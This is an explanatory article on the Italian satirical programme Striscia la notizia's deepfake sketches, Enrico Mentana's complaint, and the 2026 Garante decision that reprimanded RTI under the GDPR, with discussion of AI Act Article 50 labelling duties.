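The first fake, aired on Monday 23 September 2019, was presented as a *fuorionda* of Matteo Renzi, a clip of him speaking freely because he thought he was off air. Renzi had just left the Democratic Party, and the fake Renzi gossiped about it. He described how the prime minister, Giuseppe Conte, had reacted to the news on the telephone. He said that Conte had the face of a little priest and that Nicola Zingaretti, the party's leader, had "the charisma of Bombolo", a comic actor. He then made a rude arm gesture meant for Conte and the foreign minister, Luigi Di Maio, and spoke ill of the president, Sergio Mattarella.

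Blitz Quotidiano called this the first deepfake on Italian general-interest television. The paper said it was not very well made, given what the technique could already do, but thought inattentive viewers might have believed it. The off-air format probably helped, because viewers expect such footage to look rough and to contain something indiscreet.

Michele Anzaldi, a member of parliament for Renzi's new party, Italia Viva, asked the authorities to set limits on such videos. He had an obvious interest in protecting his leader, but he also credited Ricci with being the first to show Italians what a deepfake was. This counts in the programme's favour, because a harmless fake can teach people that video is no longer proof, provided they find out it was fake.

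The next deepfake showed Massimiliano Allegri taking revenge on Juventus, which had parted with him as coach. It was another "exclusive" clip, made by laying Allegri's face over an imitator's. In remarks that a sacked coach might well make in private, the fake Allegri called the people at the club cold and dishonest, and approved of Giuseppe Marotta and Antonio Conte, two former Juventus men who, he said in cruder terms, were out to get the better of the club.

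Striscia stated on its website that the Allegri video was false. Blitz Quotidiano asked what use that was to an elderly man, or a slightly distracted viewer, who saw the clip at dinner and did not check a computer or phone. It suspected that part of the fun was mocking people who were fooled. If so, a clear notice on the screen would have spoiled the joke, which may be why Striscia put it on the website instead.

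The Venier sketch of 11 May 2020 was more confusing because it mixed a fake with footage presented as real. A fake Mara Venier spoke to Flavio Insinna, the host of *Affari Tuoi*, about the notorious off-air clips of him that Striscia had broadcast. Insinna then took his "revenge" with an off-air clip of Venier threatening to kick out the people working with her and telling them they should be ashamed. Striscia maintained that this clip was authentic.

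Blitz Quotidiano ended its article by asking whether the woman in the second clip was really Venier or whether the clip was another of the programme's jokes. The writer was unsure despite knowing that Striscia made deepfakes and had just shown one, and despite the programme's assurance that the second clip was genuine. Less attentive viewers had even less information to judge by. Labelling a satirical deepfake does not solve this problem, since people may also stop believing the genuine footage shown beside it.

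### Mentana's complaint

Enrico Mentana, who directs and presents the news on the rival channel La7, complained to the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, about deepfake videos of him. In them he seemed to be presenting his own news programme, in his own studio and with the La7 news logo, but the script was by Striscia's writers. After the broadcasts, the full videos were posted on Striscia's website, its social media accounts and Mediaset Infinity.

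The programme made these fakes without an imitator. According to PPC Land's *Mediaset faces 30 day deadline after Italy bans Mentana deepfakes* (2026), it used AI to dub a false voice over real footage of Mentana in his studio. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Data Protection Authority* describes his image as digitally superimposed on the studio, which would be a different technique, but the Garante's decision, which PPC Land quotes at length, describes real footage with altered sound.

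Mentana argued that a great many people had believed the videos. He said a notice on a website helps only attentive readers, and a notice at the start of a video misses people who tune in halfway through. Most of the extracts on social media had not mentioned AI until his lawyers sent a letter demanding that the programme stop. He added that "deepfake" is not a common word, so even viewers who saw it might not have understood it.

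As evidence that people had been fooled, Mentana cited comments under the programme's posts calling him stupid, ignorant, drunk, a clown and a coward. These insults are weak evidence, because the commenters may have been joining in the joke or may simply dislike him. His better evidence was that many users had asked him to account for things he had apparently said. People who recognise a sketch do not usually ask its victim for an explanation. Neither kind of message shows what share of the audience was fooled.

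### The case for the programme

RTI (Reti Televisive Italiane), the Mediaset company responsible for Striscia, first invoked the freedom of satire. It cited a 2024 order of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for civil cases, under which satire need not be true because it expresses an ironic judgement through implausibility and exaggeration. Comedians have always imitated public figures, and RTI argued that it had merely replaced the human voice actor with software. It also argued that the journalism exemptions in the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, covered satire, so it did not need Mentana's consent.

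RTI had also paid for the footage under a contract with La7, signed in March 2021 and later extended. It said that La7 knew where the clips would appear, received regular reports on their use and never objected. Mentana replied that RTI had not produced a copy of the contract, and that a licence to show extracts from a news programme does not allow the buyer to alter them in ways that harm the people shown. PPC Land notes that the Garante did not dispute the licence, but the licence did not settle the matter because Mentana was not a party to the contract.

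On the notices, RTI said it had done more than the law required and could "perfectly well" have left them out. They included:

- a disclaimer about the use of AI, from the first broadcast onwards;
- an explanatory note under each video on the official website;
- on Mediaset Infinity, an indication in the title, the logos of Striscia and Canale 5, and text scrolling across the bottom of the picture.

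That is considerably more than Blitz Quotidiano described in the Allegri case, and it does not look like an attempt to pass off a fake as real. But it does not contradict Mentana's complaint about social media, where a clip most easily loses its context. Mentana argued that RTI would not have added further notices after his lawyers' letter if the fakes had been as obvious as it claimed. The point is clever but not strong, since a company may add a label simply to avoid a dispute.

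RTI also described itself as an early partner of the Polizia Postale in fighting illegal deepfakes, and pointed out that swindlers had used a deepfake of Mentana himself. It said that none of the other public figures Striscia had imitated with deepfakes since 2019 had complained. Anzaldi's appeal in 2019 does not contradict this, because he was not the person in the video.

Mentana answered the comparison with impersonators by saying that an impersonator reproduces someone's characteristic traits but does not alter recorded images of the person. The distinction matters to viewers as well as lawyers, because an audience can usually see the impersonator's own face under the wig, which reminds them throughout that they are watching a sketch. Real footage with a false voice has no such reminder unless the programme adds one.

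### What the Garante decided

The Garante adopted its decision on 23 July 2026 and published it on 7 August. The programme had aired its last episode in February, according to Il Foglio's *The Italians who called it ‘Striscia la notizia’* (2026). The case had begun in March 2025 with a request for information to RTI. Garante Privacy's *Delibera 18 dicembre 2025* (2026), issued while the case was open, is a general warning to people who use AI services to make deepfakes from the real voices or images of others.

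The Garante accepted part of RTI's argument. It agreed that the videos were an exercise of freedom of expression and that the Italian privacy code's provisions on journalism and artistic expression covered satire. A satirist can therefore use someone's personal data without consent, provided the use respects the person's rights, freedoms and dignity. The Garante's office had initially alleged a breach of Article 6 of the GDPR, which requires a legal basis for using personal data, but the final decision does not include that breach.

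The Garante ruled against the programme because the deepfake was too realistic. It found that the dubbing tools did not make the alteration clearly perceptible. The fake Mentana spoke about real news events in the place where the real one does so every evening, and his statements seemed truthful on first viewing. They were not exaggerated enough to make it plain that they were false. This finding undermined RTI's defence, because the court order it relied on protects satire on the grounds that it is implausible and exaggerated.

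The Garante considered the genuine setting particularly insidious for Mentana's personal identity and thought it increased the risk of turning him into a vehicle for disinformation. A journalist is an unusually bad subject for this kind of joke, because viewers who believe a fake newsreader may be misled about the news, which is more serious than wrongly believing that a football coach has insulted his old club.

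The Garante judged that the notices were not clear enough, "at least" for an average or inattentive public, given what such people know about technology. It wanted the notices to be more explicit and more visible at various points in the broadcast, so that they would reach inattentive viewers and those who had switched on late. Blitz Quotidiano had made essentially the same criticism of the Allegri video seven years before.

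How strict this standard is depends on which viewer it is meant to protect. PPC Land interprets it as protecting the least attentive viewer, while NicFab's *Daily Digest* (2026), a bulletin on privacy law, interprets it as requiring that the average viewer notice the disclaimer. The second interpretation is closer to the decision's wording and more practical, because no notice could reach every viewer who is looking away from the screen.

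The Garante found breaches of two GDPR articles. Article 5 requires lawful, fair and transparent use of personal data. Article 25, on data protection by design and by default, requires technical and organisational safeguards from the planning stage. RTI should have considered in advance how the videos might harm Mentana, including through their effect on viewers. Under Article 25, improving the label after a complaint does not make up for poor planning.

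The authority issued RTI a reprimand under the GDPR and ordered an entry in its internal register of breaches. It also banned RTI from using Mentana's data in the same way again, except to keep the material for possible court proceedings. The ban presumably covers the copies online as well as new sketches. Ignoring it could lead to criminal penalties as well as a fine.

The Garante imposed no fine for the videos themselves. It considered a warning proportionate because the legal question was new and the technology's limits were still unsettled, especially in entertainment, where artistic expression is involved. Its ban protects only one man from a particular use of his image and does not prohibit satirical deepfakes in general, although other public figures could now bring similar complaints with a better idea of what to argue.

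RTI had thirty days to tell the authority how it had complied, and the same period to appeal to the ordinary courts. PPC Land reported no appeal, but its article appeared on the day the decision was published, before the deadline for appealing. No public reply to the decision from RTI, Mediaset or Ricci is documented. RTI's answers during the case are the fullest account of the programme's side.

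### Article 50 of the AI Act

RTI had also argued that the EU's AI Act did not yet require it to label deepfakes. It was right about the timing, because the Garante adopted its decision ten days before the transparency duties in Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, a date Legge Zero's *Quanto sei trasparente?* also gives. But the decision was based on the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, so the argument did not help RTI.

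Article 50(4) requires those who use AI to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial or manipulated. If the work is evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional, they must still disclose the deepfake, but may do so in a way that does not hamper the audience's enjoyment. Advertising does not qualify for this lighter rule. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

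According to PPC Land, Striscia would plainly qualify as satire. That seems right for a whole episode, with its hosts, dancers and the Gabibbo, but less certain for a thirty-second clip on social media, where a viewer may see only a well-known journalist at his desk. The word "evidently" leaves room for the same dispute that Mentana and RTI had over exaggeration.

Satirists in Italy now have to comply with both the AI Act and the GDPR, and the GDPR may be stricter. A disclosure discreet enough not to spoil the joke could meet the AI Act's lighter rule but still be too discreet for the Garante. The safest solution is probably a caption that stays on screen throughout, remains visible when someone cuts the clip for social media, and says in plain Italian that the voice is not Mentana's.
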